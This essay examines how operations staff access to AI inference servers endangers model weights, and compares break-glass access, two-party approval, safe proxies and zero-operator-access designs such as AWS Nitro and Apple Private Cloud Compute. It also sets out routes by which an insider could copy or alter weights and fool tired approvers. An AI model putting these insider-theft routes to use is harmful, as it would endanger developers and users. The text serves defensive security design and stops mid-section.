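# Operations staff access to the servers that run AI models

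## Inference hosts and the people who keep them running day and night

AI companies answer users' requests from fleets of servers that have to work at every hour. Because servers break down, the companies and the firms that rent them hardware let a fair number of people inspect and repair the machines. Operations staff access means the permissions those people hold, from a remote login to a key for the server cage. These permissions are a security problem because an inference host, a server that runs a model for users, keeps the model's weights in its memory. The weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who has a copy of them can run the model. A person who can log in to repair the host may be able to make that copy.

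RAND, an American policy research organisation, interviewed 32 experts for *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), which explains why someone would steal a model. Training reportedly cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running a stolen model takes the weights, some knowledge of the model's architecture, and computing that RAND priced at under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one). The thief also avoids any monitoring and restrictions the developer placed on the model's use.

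### From storage to GPU memory

The weights of DeepSeek-V4 Pro, a large Chinese model, take up 806 GiB (about 865 gigabytes). The chip maker NVIDIA ran the model on a single server with eight GPUs, the processors that do the model's arithmetic, which is roughly 100 GiB per GPU. When such a server starts, its GPU memory is empty. NVIDIA describes the usual way of loading the weights as two steps: the host reads the weight files from storage into its main memory, then transfers them to GPU memory. Loading from cloud storage often adds another step. The default loader that Microsoft (2026) describes for its Azure cloud downloads the whole model to the host's local disk before anything reaches a GPU.

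Newer loaders skip some of these stops because expensive chips sit idle while a model loads. NVIDIA's *ModelExpress* can read the weights from local disk straight into GPU memory, or fetch them from the GPU memory of another server already running the same model. For DeepSeek-V4 Pro, the transfer between servers took under ten seconds and helped cut start-up from eight minutes to under two.

Jain, Go and Mahajan (2026) point out in *CLOAKLM* that GPUs read the weights at every step of every answer but never change them, so the weights stay unencrypted in the same place in GPU memory for as long as the service runs. Decrypting them on each read would slow the model too much.

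After a host loads a model into GPU memory, copies of the weights can remain on disk and in main memory. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports tests in which the software for a small 16-gigabyte model started in about 11 seconds on a host that had loaded it before, because the operating system had kept a copy of the weights in main memory. After the testers cleared that copy by flushing the operating system's file cache, the same start took 201 seconds.

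Some deployments spread a single model over several hosts. NVIDIA's *Fast Model Weight Loading* describes Kimi-K2.7-Code, a trillion-parameter model that occupied sixteen GPUs in two servers, with about 37 GiB on each GPU. An administrator of one server would find only half the model in its GPUs, but this offers limited protection because both servers loaded their halves from a shared file system that held the whole model.

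### Reading, copying and changing

On an ordinary server, the operating system keeps programs out of one another's memory. This stops ordinary users but not administrators, who control the operating system. On a rented virtual machine, whoever runs the hypervisor, the software that divides one physical server among several customers, has the same power. Encrypting the weights on disk and on the network is worth doing for other reasons, but it does not keep the weights from these people, because the host has to decrypt them before it can compute with them.

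Products built to close this gap are good evidence that it exists. Confidential computing is a set of hardware features that hide a running program's memory from the rest of the machine, and NVIDIA says its purpose is to protect that memory from an operator with access to the hypervisor or even the system itself. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) lists system administrators among the parties that this hardware treats as untrusted. Jain and colleagues, who scramble the layout of weights in GPU memory to make them harder to steal, concede that their method fails against anyone who controls the host's operating system or hypervisor.

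Someone who can read the weights must still get hundreds of gigabytes out of the data centre's network to steal them, and RAND doubts that a fragment as small as one per cent of a model would be of much use. Theft is much easier where nothing limits outgoing traffic, and RAND objects to letting even authorised staff read the weights directly because it makes copying trivial. Within the data centre, software routinely copies the entire model from one server to another, as in the ten-second transfer.

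Changing the weights is a separate power, and a limit on outgoing data does not prevent it because nothing needs to leave. RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle* names degraded performance and targeted attacks among the results of altered weights. An alteration in one host's GPU memory would normally last until the next reload, while an alteration to the stored files would reach every host that loads them afterwards. With server-to-server loading, however, a tampered host could pass its altered weights on to new hosts. *Securing AI Model Weights* deals only with theft, so RAND's levels do not cover tampering, even if a company cites them as a measure of its security in general.

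### Who needs to get in

Site-reliability engineers, the software engineers responsible for keeping a service running, do most of this work. *On-Call*, a chapter in Google's workbook on site reliability, lists what a new team had to practise before its first shift: moving traffic away from a failing group of servers, rolling back a bad release, blocking unwanted requests, and bringing up extra capacity. An engineer can do most of this from a control panel without opening a session on any individual server.

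The developers who wrote the serving software get involved when those measures fail. At Google, they usually keep their own round-the-clock rotation so that the reliability engineers can always pass a problem to them. The developers are more likely to need to look inside a running program, which conflicts directly with security because, as RAND notes, popular debugging software gives its users full access to the weights.

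Cloud-provider staff maintain the buildings, the machines and the hypervisor, and sometimes help customers with repairs. When the note-taking company Evernote moved to Google's cloud, the two firms agreed that serious alerts would page Google's engineers as well as Evernote's, because faults can occur in layers the customer cannot see. Contractors have access for narrower purposes. RAND's examples include outside experts who help configure servers and firms that manage a customer's cloud spending. The hardware vendor's engineers diagnose faulty GPUs and supply new firmware, the software built into the device.

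Remote repairs over the ordinary network range from pressing a restart button in a fleet-management tool to interactive access, a live session in which a person can type any command the system allows. Both may fail if the operating system has crashed. Most servers therefore contain a second, much smaller computer, the baseboard management controller, with its own processor and usually its own network connection. It runs even when the main machine is switched off, and a remote technician can use it to cut and restore the power, watch the screen output, read fault records or replace firmware.

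The management controller saves staff many trips to the data centre. It also works beneath the operating system, whose permissions and logs do not cover it, so a company that guards its logins but neglects its controllers leaves a way to bypass those logins. RAND's examples of real weaknesses include firmware flaws in management controllers that endangered millions of data-centre servers and came to light after a breach of the hardware maker Gigabyte.

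Some faults, such as a dead GPU, memory module or cable, require a technician to go to the rack and replace the part. Cutting the power normally clears main memory and GPU memory within moments, so a server that is off holds model weights only if they are stored on its disks. It therefore matters whether the software that loads the weights leaves a copy there. RAND still judges that an intruder with physical access can usually get to the information, and it lists maintenance and cleaning among the pretexts for entering the room.

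### Following the sun

The number of people needed to keep inference hosts running depends on how quickly someone must respond to a fault. Google's *Being On-Call* gives typical response times of five minutes for services that users depend on directly and thirty minutes for less urgent systems. A service that promises to be available 99.99% of the time may be down for only about 13 minutes in a quarter. That limit is harder to meet with AI models, because a crashed instance has to reload its weights. *InstantInfer* (2026) reports start-up times of around 50 seconds for models under 10 billion parameters and around 300 seconds for those above 400 billion. Users may never notice one host restarting in a large fleet. If every host went down together, a single reload of a very large model would use more than a third of the quarter's allowed downtime, not counting the time someone took to wake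 up and find the fault.

Google sizes its teams so that two people, a primary and a secondary, are always on call and no engineer spends more than a quarter of the time on call. With week-long shifts, a single site needs eight engineers, each on duty one week in four. Night shifts are bad for people's health, so for services that justify it Google prefers a follow-the-sun rotation, in which two offices in distant time zones each cover their own daytime and write a handover note at the end of the shift. The recommended minimum is then six engineers per site. The later workbook also arrives at six, a bare minimum of five plus a spare, and by the same reasoning raises the single-site team to nine.

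Sparing people the night shift therefore means giving access to three or four more people, often in a second country. AI developers do hire reliability engineers far from headquarters. Anthropic's *Staff Software Engineer, AI Reliability Engineering* (2026) advertises a post in Dublin on a team whose work extends from the customer's software down to the chips, including during incidents. Google's guidance also favours small teams, for a reason unrelated to theft. Engineers who are on call less than once or twice a quarter lose touch with the system, so a rotation should not grow much beyond what the work requires.

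Suppose two offices cover one AI service with Google's minimum staffing. The service's developers keep their own rotation at a single site. The hardware vendor promises help at any hour, and we assume it staffs its support desk as Google would, with six people at each of two sites.

| Group | Sites | People who hold access | On duty at any moment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site-reliability engineers | 2 | 12 | 2 |
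| Developers | 1 | 8 | 2 |
| Vendor's support engineers | 2 | 12 | 2 |
| Total | | 32 | 6 |

Thirty-two is probably low for a real service, because it leaves out the cloud provider's technicians, any contractors, and the people who administer the login system and could grant themselves any access.

### RAND's five levels

Whether thirty-two is too many depends on who the likely thief is, and RAND grades security by the kind of attacker a system can withstand. A system at Security Level 1 (SL1) can probably stop amateurs. SL2 should stop most professional attackers looking for easy targets, but it does not cover insiders, although RAND calls them one of the biggest risks at that level. SL3 is meant to withstand criminal syndicates and insiders, SL4 most standard operations by the leading state-sponsored groups, and SL5 most top-priority operations by the world's most capable states. RAND wrote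 in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5. It lists security measures for each level as a benchmark, not as a certification standard.

SL3 allows at most 100 people to run their own code on the weights through an interface that restricts output, at most 50 to work with them freely on an isolated network, and at most 20 to have access that would let them make copies. An ordinary inference host is connected to the outside world and its administrators can access everything on it, so if all 32 people in the example have administrator rights, they exceed the limit of 20 that applies. SL3 also bars third-party services from the weights, which rules out the vendor's 12. That leaves exactly 20 staff, with no room for a new hire, and SL3 would require them to renew their permissions periodically.

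RAND's experts disagreed sharply about such limits. Some insisted that weights cannot be secure unless the number of people with access falls to roughly the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified. RAND's list for SL5, the top level of its scale, puts security ahead of availability, for example by banning the connection of outside devices to the isolated network, even to debug a critical fault in the live service.

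People who build and guard these fleets have proposed five ways to reduce the risk from staff access. The first is to reserve logins for emergencies (break-glass access) and to require approvals, time limits and logs. The second, zero operator access, is more drastic and means building servers that no one can log in to. The third is confidential computing, in which operators can administer a machine but the hardware prevents them from reading its memory. The fourth is to employ fewer staff, vet them, and escort anyone who comes from outside. The fifth assumes that someone will eventually be able to read the model's weights, and limits how much data can leave the building.

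## The case for emergency access with approval, time limits and logs

Fleet-management panels have controls for the faults people expected, but serious outages often come from other faults, such as a new GPU driver that hangs only under one pattern of traffic. To find the cause, an engineer has to run a command, read the result and use it to choose the next command, and no one can build that sequence into a panel in advance. This is the main argument for letting people keep some way of logging in to inference hosts.

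A team without emergency access has to write a new diagnostic tool while the service is down, get a colleague to review it, and release it through a deployment system that may itself have failed. Some companies have had longer outages because a fault locked their own engineers out. A ban on direct access can also lead a frustrated team to build its own route in secret, which security staff can't monitor as they could an official one. *Building Secure and Reliable Systems* (2020), a book by engineers at Google, lists users' wish to connect directly to live systems among the obstacles to restricting access. Google deals with this by guaranteeing engineers a way to connect during emergencies.

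This proposal would replace the usual arrangement, in which dozens of administrators hold permanent rights to every host, with temporary rights. With just-in-time access, an engineer gets permission for one task, and the permission expires automatically after a set time. Under two-party authorization, software blocks a sensitive action until a second person approves it. Break-glass access, named after the glass people break to reach a fire alarm, lets an engineer bypass these restrictions in an emergency, but it triggers an immediate alert and a later review. Companies can add all three to the servers they already own, which makes this the cheapest of the five answers to adopt.

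### A page at three in the morning

Suppose an AI service has reliability engineers in Dublin and California but developers only in California. At 11 a.m. in Dublin, GPUs in one region start to fail. The Dublin engineer on duty moves users' traffic to other regions and restarts the affected hosts from a control panel, but they fail again within minutes. She pages the on-call developer in California, where it is 3 a.m., and he decides he needs to look inside a running host.

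An operations engineer files a request for administrator rights on one host. The access system checks that he is on the current rota and that he has signed in from a company laptop with a physical security key. These checks keep out a stranger who has stolen his password or a colleague from an unrelated team, but not an intruder who already controls the laptop. Limiting the request to one host protects the rest of the fleet from his mistakes, but it does little to protect the model's weights, because that host may hold all of them.

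The system also requires a reason, and he links the request to the incident report. A dishonest engineer would have to make up a story that fits a real incident and leave it on record. This is a modest obstacle for an engineer who handles real incidents every week, and it is no obstacle for one who can cause an incident.

The request then goes to the engineer in Dublin for approval. She is awake, she has been working on the fault for an hour, and she can tell whether logging in to that host makes sense. An approver in another time zone is also less likely to be a close friend of the person asking. Requiring her approval stops a lone thief, or an outsider using one stolen account, if she reads the request before agreeing to it.

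Once the approver agrees, the system issues a credential that gives the developer access to one host for one hour. After that, a copy of the credential is useless. During the hour, however, the developer has the same power as a permanent administrator, and that is enough time to copy a large model. The weights of DeepSeek-V4 Pro would cross a network connection of ten gigabits per second in under twelve minutes if nothing slowed them down, which is one reason Anthropic also limits how fast data can leave.

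The developer reaches the host through a gateway that records his commands and their output. The recording must be stored on a system he does not control, because an administrator can alter the logs on the host itself. The recording deters people who believe somebody will review it, and it helps investigators later. It does not stop a theft in progress unless a person or an automatic alarm is monitoring the session, and a record of typed commands may show little about what a long script did.

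When the hour is up, the system disconnects him and withdraws the permission, even if he forgets to log out. Without expiry, forgotten permissions can accumulate until half a department has access it no longer needs. Expiry does not remove a program he left running, so the fleet's software should wipe and rebuild the host before it handles users' requests again. If the repair takes longer than an hour, he has to ask again, and an approver who said yes the first time will probably say yes again.

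The next day, someone who took no part in the repair compares the session recording with the stated reason. If the developer changed the weights in GPU memory, reloading them repairs the damage, but if he copied them, the review comes too late because nobody can recall a copy. More routinely, the reviewer learns which commands the developer needed, and the team can build them into the control panel so that the next fault of this kind requires no login.

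Now suppose that every region had failed at once and nobody in Dublin was answering. For a service that promises 99.99% availability, a five-minute wait for approval would use up more than a third of the quarter's allowed downtime. The developer would then break the glass, which means he gets his credential without a second person's approval and the system immediately alerts the security team. In the original example, traffic had already moved elsewhere, so the same five minutes would have had almost no effect on users. Most repairs to a large fleet can wait like that, so if a company's engineers break the glass every week, its normal approval process is probably too slow.

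Emergency access is also the obvious route for a dishonest employee, who needs no accomplice if he can cause or exaggerate an emergency. A company can make this harder by defining emergencies in advance and using its monitoring software, rather than the word of the person requesting access, to confirm that one is under way.

### Colluding and tired approvers

Security specialists put so much weight on the second person because requiring one greatly reduces the risk of theft. Take the 32 people who held access in the earlier staffing example, and suppose each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being willing to steal the model. If any of them can act alone, the chance that at least one is willing is about 32 × 0.001, or roughly 3%. If the theft takes two willing people, there are 496 possible pairs, each with a one-in-a-million chance of both being willing, so the chance falls to about 0.05%.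 The one-in-a-thousand figure is invented, but the reduction is large for any small probability.

The calculation treats each person's honesty as independent of everyone else's. That is reasonable for a lone employee with debts or a grudge, but much less so for a foreign intelligence service, which can recruit or threaten one team member and then use that person to find another.

It also assumes that an honest approver refuses a bad request. If approvers agree to nine requests in ten without reading them, a lone thief succeeds nine times in ten, and the risk rises back to almost 3%. I think this is the more serious weakness, because a thief can exploit it without an accomplice. Nearly every request is honest, so a careful approver will find nothing wrong for months, and most people in that position eventually stop reading. Miller (2026), in *Azure Lockbox Helps Customers Control Data Access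 by Microsoft*, warns of this alert fatigue among people who approve access for Microsoft's support staff. He advises sending each request only to someone responsible for the system in question. Requesters who can choose their approver will soon learn which colleague never asks questions, so it would also help if the software made the choice.

The American standards agency NIST includes two-party authorization, which it calls dual authorization, in its catalogue of security controls. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the entry in its draft rules for the highest of RAND's security levels. NIST says that the practice reduces the risk from insiders and suggests rotating the duty of approval to make collusion harder. Rotation works because a thief cannot predict whose agreement he will need. It also makes more work for on-call teams, because each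 additional approver must know the system well enough to recognise a strange request.

NIST also warns organisations to consider the risk of requiring two people "when immediate responses are necessary to ensure public and environmental safety". Defenders of break-glass access can fairly cite this, but it concerns only danger to people and their surroundings. It offers little support to a company that wants to skip the second approval because an outage is costing it money. It would apply more plainly to a model that an ambulance service relied on. NIST leaves organisations to weigh the risk of delay against the risk of letting one person act alone.

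For work on the weights, Thiergart and colleagues add that at least one of the two people must come from the most thoroughly vetted group of staff. They also ask for technical enforcement, for example by splitting a cryptographic key so that neither person can act alone. In addition to approval, their draft bans interactive coding environments from the isolated systems that hold the most sensitive models, and requires developers to test and sign all code before it runs there.

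### Google's checked commands

An approver who grants an hour of administrator access is approving commands they haven't seen. Google made the approver's job easier by letting them review one command at a time, through what it calls safe proxies. A safe proxy is a program that sits between engineers and the live servers, which accept instructions only from the proxy. Engineers can use it to restart a machine or examine a fault without opening a remote shell.

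The book's example is the Tool Proxy, which runs command-line tools on an engineer's behalf. To stop a job on Borg, the system that runs programs across Google's data centres, an engineer types the usual command at her own workstation with a short prefix that sends it to the proxy. The proxy logs the request and checks a written policy to confirm that she belongs to the group of administrators. Because the command is sensitive, the proxy waits for approval from someone in a second group, the administrators' leads, before it runs the command and returns the result. The servers reject any direct connection from her unless somebody has invoked emergency access, known as breakglass.

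This improves on the approved login. The approver in Dublin would see a request to restart a particular host and could judge it in seconds. A restart returns only a short status message, whereas a person with an open shell could request anything on the machine. The proxy can also limit the rate of restarts, so that a mistyped command does not take down a whole region before someone notices.

How well the weights are protected depends on the policy. The sample policy in Google's book lets administrators run the Borg tool with any options once a lead has approved, which leaves much of the judgement to the lead. If a company permits a debugging tool that reads memory, the proxy will pass the tool's output to whoever requested it. Google lists policy errors as a drawback, along with the cost of maintenance and the risk of a single point of failure, which it reduces by running several copies of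 the proxy. An attacker might also try to take over the proxy. To guard against this, Google has the proxy act only with the permissions of the person making the request, rather than with broad permissions of its own.

Safe proxies are part of a wider project called Zero Touch Prod. "Prod" is short for production, the live systems that users depend on. The project requires every change to production to be made by automation, checked by software beforehand, or made through a break-glass procedure that leaves an audit trail. It was as much about accidents as about crime. *Zero Touch Prod* (Czapiński and Wolafka, 2019) begins with typing errors, faulty configuration files and tests mistakenly run on live systems, and only then mentions malicious insiders.

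Google estimates that Zero Touch Prod could have prevented or mitigated about 13% of the outages it evaluated. According to slides by Wolafka (2019), the team set criteria for which outages were relevant, applied them to a sample of postmortems (reports engineers write after an incident), and extrapolated to the rest. The team found that the savings were significantly higher than the cost of adopting the system. The slides give the 13% as a share of outages "in scope", while the book gives it as a share of all the outages Google evaluated, and these may not be the same set.

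The estimate suggests that some restrictions on engineers can improve uptime. If a proxy could catch the human errors behind one outage in eight, a company might adopt it for reliability alone and also improve its security. But Google produced the figure itself, before current AI services existed, and the published figure does not account for repairs delayed by waiting for approval. It also does not measure protection against theft, because a thief who copies the weights without breaking anything causes no outage and so would not appear in a postmortem.

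### What Anthropic and OpenAI have published

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes a procedure close to the one in the night-time example. An employee who needs access to model weights must sign in with a physical security key, give a justification, and get authorization from a second person at the time of the request. The permission then expires automatically. In May 2025, when Anthropic released its model Claude Opus 4, it announced this procedure as one of more than 100 new controls. The company also requires the outside companies that host its models to have equivalent controls, including approval of access.

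Anthropic says it aims to make it less likely that compromising any one account exposes the weights. Its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), which is on the company's own scale and not RAND's, is meant to stop what it calls basic insiders, meaning employees with no access to the systems that process weights. Anthropic does not claim that ASL-3 stops sophisticated insiders, who are people with lasting access to those systems or people who "can request time-limited access" to them.

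By this definition, which seems right to me, both people in the night-time example would be sophisticated insiders, and so would everyone else on their rotas. Just-in-time access reduces the number of people who can read the weights at any given moment, often to zero, but not the number who could obtain that access. By that second count, the 32 people in the staffing example still exceed RAND's SL3 limit of 20, though each of them would have to request access first and leave a record of the request.

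At the time, Anthropic said it was still working to reduce exceptions to its controls and ways around them, and in its shorter announcement it promised further work on sophisticated insiders. A company with a strict procedure can still have quite loose access if it grants many exceptions, so the number of exceptions would be worth publishing.

OpenAI's best-known account, *Securing research infrastructure for advanced AI*, is older and concerns its research systems more than the servers that answer users. It describes an internal service called AccessManager. People often request far more access than they need because the broad role is the one they have heard of, so when an employee searches for a resource, OpenAI's models (GPT-4 at the time) suggest a narrower role that would be enough to reach it. People check the suggestion, and a role's policy can require approval from more than one person.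 According to *OpenAI Shares Insights on How It's Securing AI Research Infrastructure*, a summary by the technology news site Maginative, access through the service is time-limited, and access to unreleased weights always needs several approvals.

Narrower roles would also help in the night-time example. If the developer could have asked for permission to read GPU error records, he might never have needed administrator rights. OpenAI has said that, in its work with governments abroad, no person or organisation gains access without its direct approval. That is a firm commitment about outsiders, but it doesn't cover how OpenAI's own staff get access.

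### Microsoft's engineers and their customers

Microsoft has published the most detail, and its procedures matter to any AI developer that rents servers from its Azure cloud. Its engineers have no standing access to customers' content by default. According to Microsoft's *Identity and access management overview*, an engineer who needs more access asks for it through an internal tool called Lockbox, which automatically rejects requests outside the engineer's role. A reviewer must approve the rest, and the permission expires after a set period. Engineers connect from workstations that have only the software the job requires and disabled USB ports, which make it harder to copy data to a memory stick. For Microsoft 365, its office software, Microsoft adds that no account may hold a role that lets its owner approve their own requests. Engineers there use read access to general system information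 for ordinary troubleshooting.

Microsoft also reports figures on its security programme, the Secure Future Initiative. In April 2025, *Securing our future* (2025) reported that 92% of employees' everyday work accounts used a form of sign-in that resists phishing, in which attackers trick people into entering their credentials on a fake page. The November edition of *Securing our future* (2025) gave 99.6% of employees and devices, and *Securing our future* (2026), from July, gave 99.97% of user-device pairs. Microsoft changed what it was counting each time, so the three numbers do not form an exact trend, though the direction is clear. Some credentials work in two separate environments, so an intruder in one can use them to enter the other. Microsoft had isolated about 94% of these in April 2025 and 98.7% by July 2026.

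These are good results against impostors, but they have little to do with an authorised engineer who misuses a session. None of the three announcements gives the number of just-in-time requests, the share that reviewers refused, or how often anyone used emergency access. The refusal rate would be especially informative, since a rate very close to zero might mean that reviewers approve everything. Microsoft comes closest to providing such figures in a progress summary from the end of 2025. The company says it requires locked-down devices for all access to production, and that for its source code and engineering systems it has "reduced" standing administrator access and now requires just-in-time elevation. It also says a programme to cut high privileges is 78% complete, but that programme concerns applications. These matter too, because an application with permanent high privileges offers a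 way around all the rules for people.

Customer Lockbox extends the approval to the customer. According to Microsoft, the process on Azure starts when a customer opens a support ticket. The assigned engineer tries the standard tools first and, if those fail, requests temporary access, which may need a Microsoft manager's approval. If the work requires direct access to the customer's data, the request then goes by email to the customer's designated approver, who can accept or refuse it. If nobody answers within four days, the request expires. The feature covers rented virtual machines, so a developer that runs its own model on Azure could use it to refuse a support engineer access to the machines that hold the weights.

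The customer has to switch on Customer Lockbox. ASD, Australia's signals intelligence and cyber security agency, points out that without it, Microsoft's support engineers need only internal approval from Microsoft to reach an organisation's content. With it, the customer gets an audit record that includes the date and the address of the engineer's machine, but lists the user only as "Microsoft Operator". A customer who found something suspicious would have to ask Microsoft who the engineer was.

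Microsoft's just-in-time rules can also conflict with the customer's. Many customers make their own administrators' rights temporary. An administrator must then activate the right to approve Lockbox requests before a request begins, because Microsoft does not recognise roles activated afterwards. An administrator who activates the role only after seeing an overnight email about the request may be unable to approve the repair.

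Microsoft does not email customers a Customer Lockbox request when it must act urgently to restore a service, prevent the loss of customers' data or investigate a security incident. It calls these cases "break glass" events and says that they are rare and mostly do not require access to customers' data. The exemption is sensible, since a four-day wait would not help a customer whose servers are down. But it also means that a developer who relies on Customer Lockbox to protect its weights cannot veto access during an emergency, and Microsoft decides what counts as an emergency.

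## The case for servers that no one can log in to

An emergency exemption like Microsoft's is possible only because someone can still log in. Apple and AWS, Amazon's cloud business, have built servers that no one can log in to, including their own staff. AWS calls this zero operator access, and also gives operators no way to read the server's memory.

Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, which introduced the servers behind Apple's AI features in 2024, accepts that the controls on emergency logins may be well designed. It objects that once someone has logged in, it is "exceptionally difficult to place enforceable limits" on their access. An administrator trying to rescue data from a failing server could accidentally copy users' private data, and ransomware gangs steal administrators' credentials to copy it deliberately. The developer in the night-time example had to pass several checks to reach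 one host, but he could then type any command for the next hour.

Apple therefore allows no privileged interface that would let staff bypass its privacy guarantees, even to fix an outage. It also allows no way to add one while the server is running, for instance by loading extra software. The second rule matters as much as the first because an administrator who can install software can install a remote shell.

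An attacker can get into a server that accepts logins by stealing a password or persuading a tired approver to grant a request. If the server accepts no logins, the stolen password gives the attacker only the remaining controls, such as a restart button. To read the weights, the attacker would have to change the server's software before it is deployed, find a flaw in it, or attack the hardware. All of these are possible, but harder than persuading someone to approve a request. AWS acknowledges that in rare cases its staff cannot debug a fault on the server where it occurs, but still considers this the better trade-off for customers.

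### AWS Nitro

A company that rents a server from AWS usually gets a virtual machine on EC2, Amazon's server-rental service. All modern EC2 servers run on the Nitro System, which AWS launched in 2017 so that its own staff could not use the hypervisor to read customers' memory.

AWS's *The components of the Nitro System* explains that customers' programs run on the server's main board, while AWS's own networking, storage and management software runs on Nitro Cards. These are small, separate computers in the same case, with their own chips and firmware. The keys that encrypt customers' disks and network traffic exist in readable form only in the cards' memory, where neither AWS staff nor the customer's programs can reach them.

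One card, the Nitro Controller, is the only gateway between the server and the systems AWS uses to manage its fleet. Staff do maintenance by sending requests through a fixed set of administrative interfaces. The controller logs each request and checks that the sender has permission for that operation.

*Affirmations sur les API et la sécurité d'AWS Nitro System* (Redford and Kuan, 2023), the French edition of a review by the security consultancy NCC Group, reports that operators using these interfaces cannot run arbitrary commands, install a one-off patch or move a customer's data to another machine. There is no emergency procedure for switching off the protections. Operators' credentials expire quickly, and a quota limits how many machines each operator can affect in a given period. Redford and Kuan judge that an attack through these interfaces would do about as much damage as a small hardware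 failure. Some customers would lose their servers for a while, but nobody would read their data.

The hypervisor still has to run on the main board, so AWS has reduced it to a few functions. It starts and stops virtual machines, divides the memory and processors among them, and assigns them GPUs. It has no shell, no networking software and no general-purpose file system. An attacker who exploited a bug in it would find none of the usual tools for exploring the machine or sending data out. If the attacker tried to contact the cards, they would reject the attempt and raise an alarm.

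On a Nitro server, a security chip sits between the main processor and the baseboard management controller and can block the connection between them. The baseboard management controller is a maintenance computer that is not subject to the operating system's logins. When the server starts, the chip keeps the main processor and the maintenance computer switched off until the Nitro Controller has checked their firmware. The Nitro Controller checks its own software first, and if it finds a change, the server goes out of service without hosting any customers.

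AWS promises that its staff cannot reach customers' data, which includes the weights that an AI developer loads onto a rented server. But Nitro keeps out only AWS staff. The developer controls the operating system inside its virtual machine and can leave SSH (Secure Shell, the standard program for remote logins) open to all 20 of its own engineers in the earlier staffing example. EC2 also offers customers a serial console, a text connection that works even when the virtual machine's network does not. A developer that wants a server that no one can log in to has to close both routes itself.

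### Mantle and Amazon Bedrock

AWS closed those routes on its own AI service, Amazon Bedrock, which sells access to models from several companies. AWS both provides Bedrock's virtual machines and runs the service on them. Nitro stops AWS staff from reaching into a virtual machine from its host, but without further restrictions they could still log in to it, as any customer can with its own. Both of Bedrock's public interfaces now use Mantle, the software that runs the models, according to AWS's *Inference endpoints supported by Amazon Bedrock*.

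AWS's *Exploring the zero operator access design of Mantle* describes a service without SSH, serial consoles, or Session Manager, AWS's program for opening remote sessions. Engineers manage Mantle through automation and restricted interfaces instead. The service accepts an update only after verifying its signature, so an engineer cannot quietly add a login program. The parts of Mantle that handle model weights also undergo attestation, in which the hardware signs a report of the software they are running.

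AWS adds that the companies whose models it offers have no access to the account in which the models run. Anthropic's on-call engineers therefore cannot log in to the Bedrock servers that run Claude. Amazon's cannot either, so no one has a login to the servers that hold those copies of the weights.

AWS's stated guarantee, however, covers customers' data, which on Bedrock means prompts and answers. If one of Mantle's administrative interfaces could copy a model to another machine, that guarantee would still hold, because the weights contain no Bedrock customer's prompt. *Overview of the AWS Nitro System* (Wilson, 2026), a talk by an AWS vice president, does list keeping "inputs or model weights" from operators among the challenges of running AI. But the talk presents this as a requirement, whereas AWS has written its restrictions on operators into its legally binding service terms. A developer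 that puts its model on Bedrock would benefit from an equally explicit promise about the weights.

Even the guarantee about prompts has exceptions. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* makes zero operator access "subject to" the company's rules for detecting misuse of particular models. Users of Claude Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 must normally agree to let AWS keep their prompts and the model's answers for up to 30 days. AWS's *Data retention* explains that AWS staff may review them because the model's provider requires it. Reviewers work from stored copies, so they don't need to log in to the servers. The weights have a similar weakness, since Mantle has to load them from storage, and the people who administer that storage may not need a server login to reach them.

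### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Apple built the original Private Cloud Compute servers around its own chips and gave them a cut-down version of the software that runs iPhones and Macs, without remote shells or debugging tools. A separate security processor, the Secure Enclave, loads a list of programs that Apple has signed and approved for that server, and the server will run nothing else. The list cannot change while the server is on. Apple also blocks programs from generating new code as they run, a common way of speeding up AI software. These restrictions would make it very hard for an intruder who found a flaw to bring in his own tools.

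Apple protects the model files against alteration in the same way as the programs. The security firm Trail of Bits had developed an attack called Sleepy Pickle, which exploits features of the programming language Python to swap a model's weights as the model loads. In *PCC*, its commentary on Apple's announcement, the firm expected Apple's signed code, which is not written in Python, to prevent such attacks.

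Logs need similar treatment, because engineers read them to find faults and a program on an ordinary server can write any text to them. Apple gives the example of a machine that distributes traffic and ends up recording thousands of users' requests during a troubleshooting session. Apple's own servers have no general-purpose log and can report only fields that its engineers have specified and reviewed in advance. Similarly, in one of Google's designs for confidential computing, software discards any measurement that wasn't declared in advance and restricts the values of the rest.

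The restriction on values also helps to protect model weights. If a server reports one measurement every second, and the measurement has 16 permitted values, each report can carry at most four bits. A thief would need about 55,000 years to smuggle out DeepSeek-V4 Pro's 865 gigabytes of weights this way, or 55 years with a thousand such measurements. A log that accepted free text could carry the same data as fast as the network allowed.

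Trail of Bits pointed out that Apple had given up some ability to monitor its servers, and perhaps some reliability, in exchange for privacy. For example, engineers might not notice that users' requests had drifted from the model's training data. The firm also said that nobody could judge the log restrictions properly without knowing which fields Apple allowed. Apple has since published the source code of the program that filters the logs.

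Apple assumes that a very capable attacker with physical access to a server might defeat its hardware protections and read data as the server processes it. To make this harder, Apple takes high-resolution images of each server's components before sealing the case and activating a tamper switch. It also prevents an attacker from steering a chosen person's requests to a captured server, so he would see only a small share of all requests. This is a good defence for users, but it doesn't protect the weights, because every server running a given model needs the same weights and a thief could take them from any server he captured.

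When Apple extended Private Cloud Compute to Google's data centres in 2026, its *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* still listed the ban on privileged access as a core requirement.

### Talos Linux

A company can get rid of the shell without designing its own hardware. Talos Linux, from Sidero Labs, is a freely available operating system for servers that run Kubernetes, a widely used program for distributing work across a fleet. It has no SSH and no shell. Administrators identify themselves with certificates and send commands to an interface that can restart the machine, show its logs or install a new version of the system.

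Removing the shell does not by itself keep administrators away from the weights. On Talos, a person with the most powerful role can copy files, possibly including a model, off the server through the interface. Someone who controls Kubernetes can also start a program with broad rights over the host and open a shell inside it, unless the company's policies forbid this. Bottlerocket, a similar system from AWS, also has no shell, but an administrator can switch on an extra component that accepts SSH logins. This makes it closer to break-glass access than to Nitro. A company that adopts either system still has to check whether each remaining command could reveal the contents of memory or disk.

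### Repairs from outside the server

If the Dublin engineer whose GPUs fail at 11 a.m. worked on servers that no one could log in to, she would have much the same control panel, but the developer in California could no longer open a session for her.

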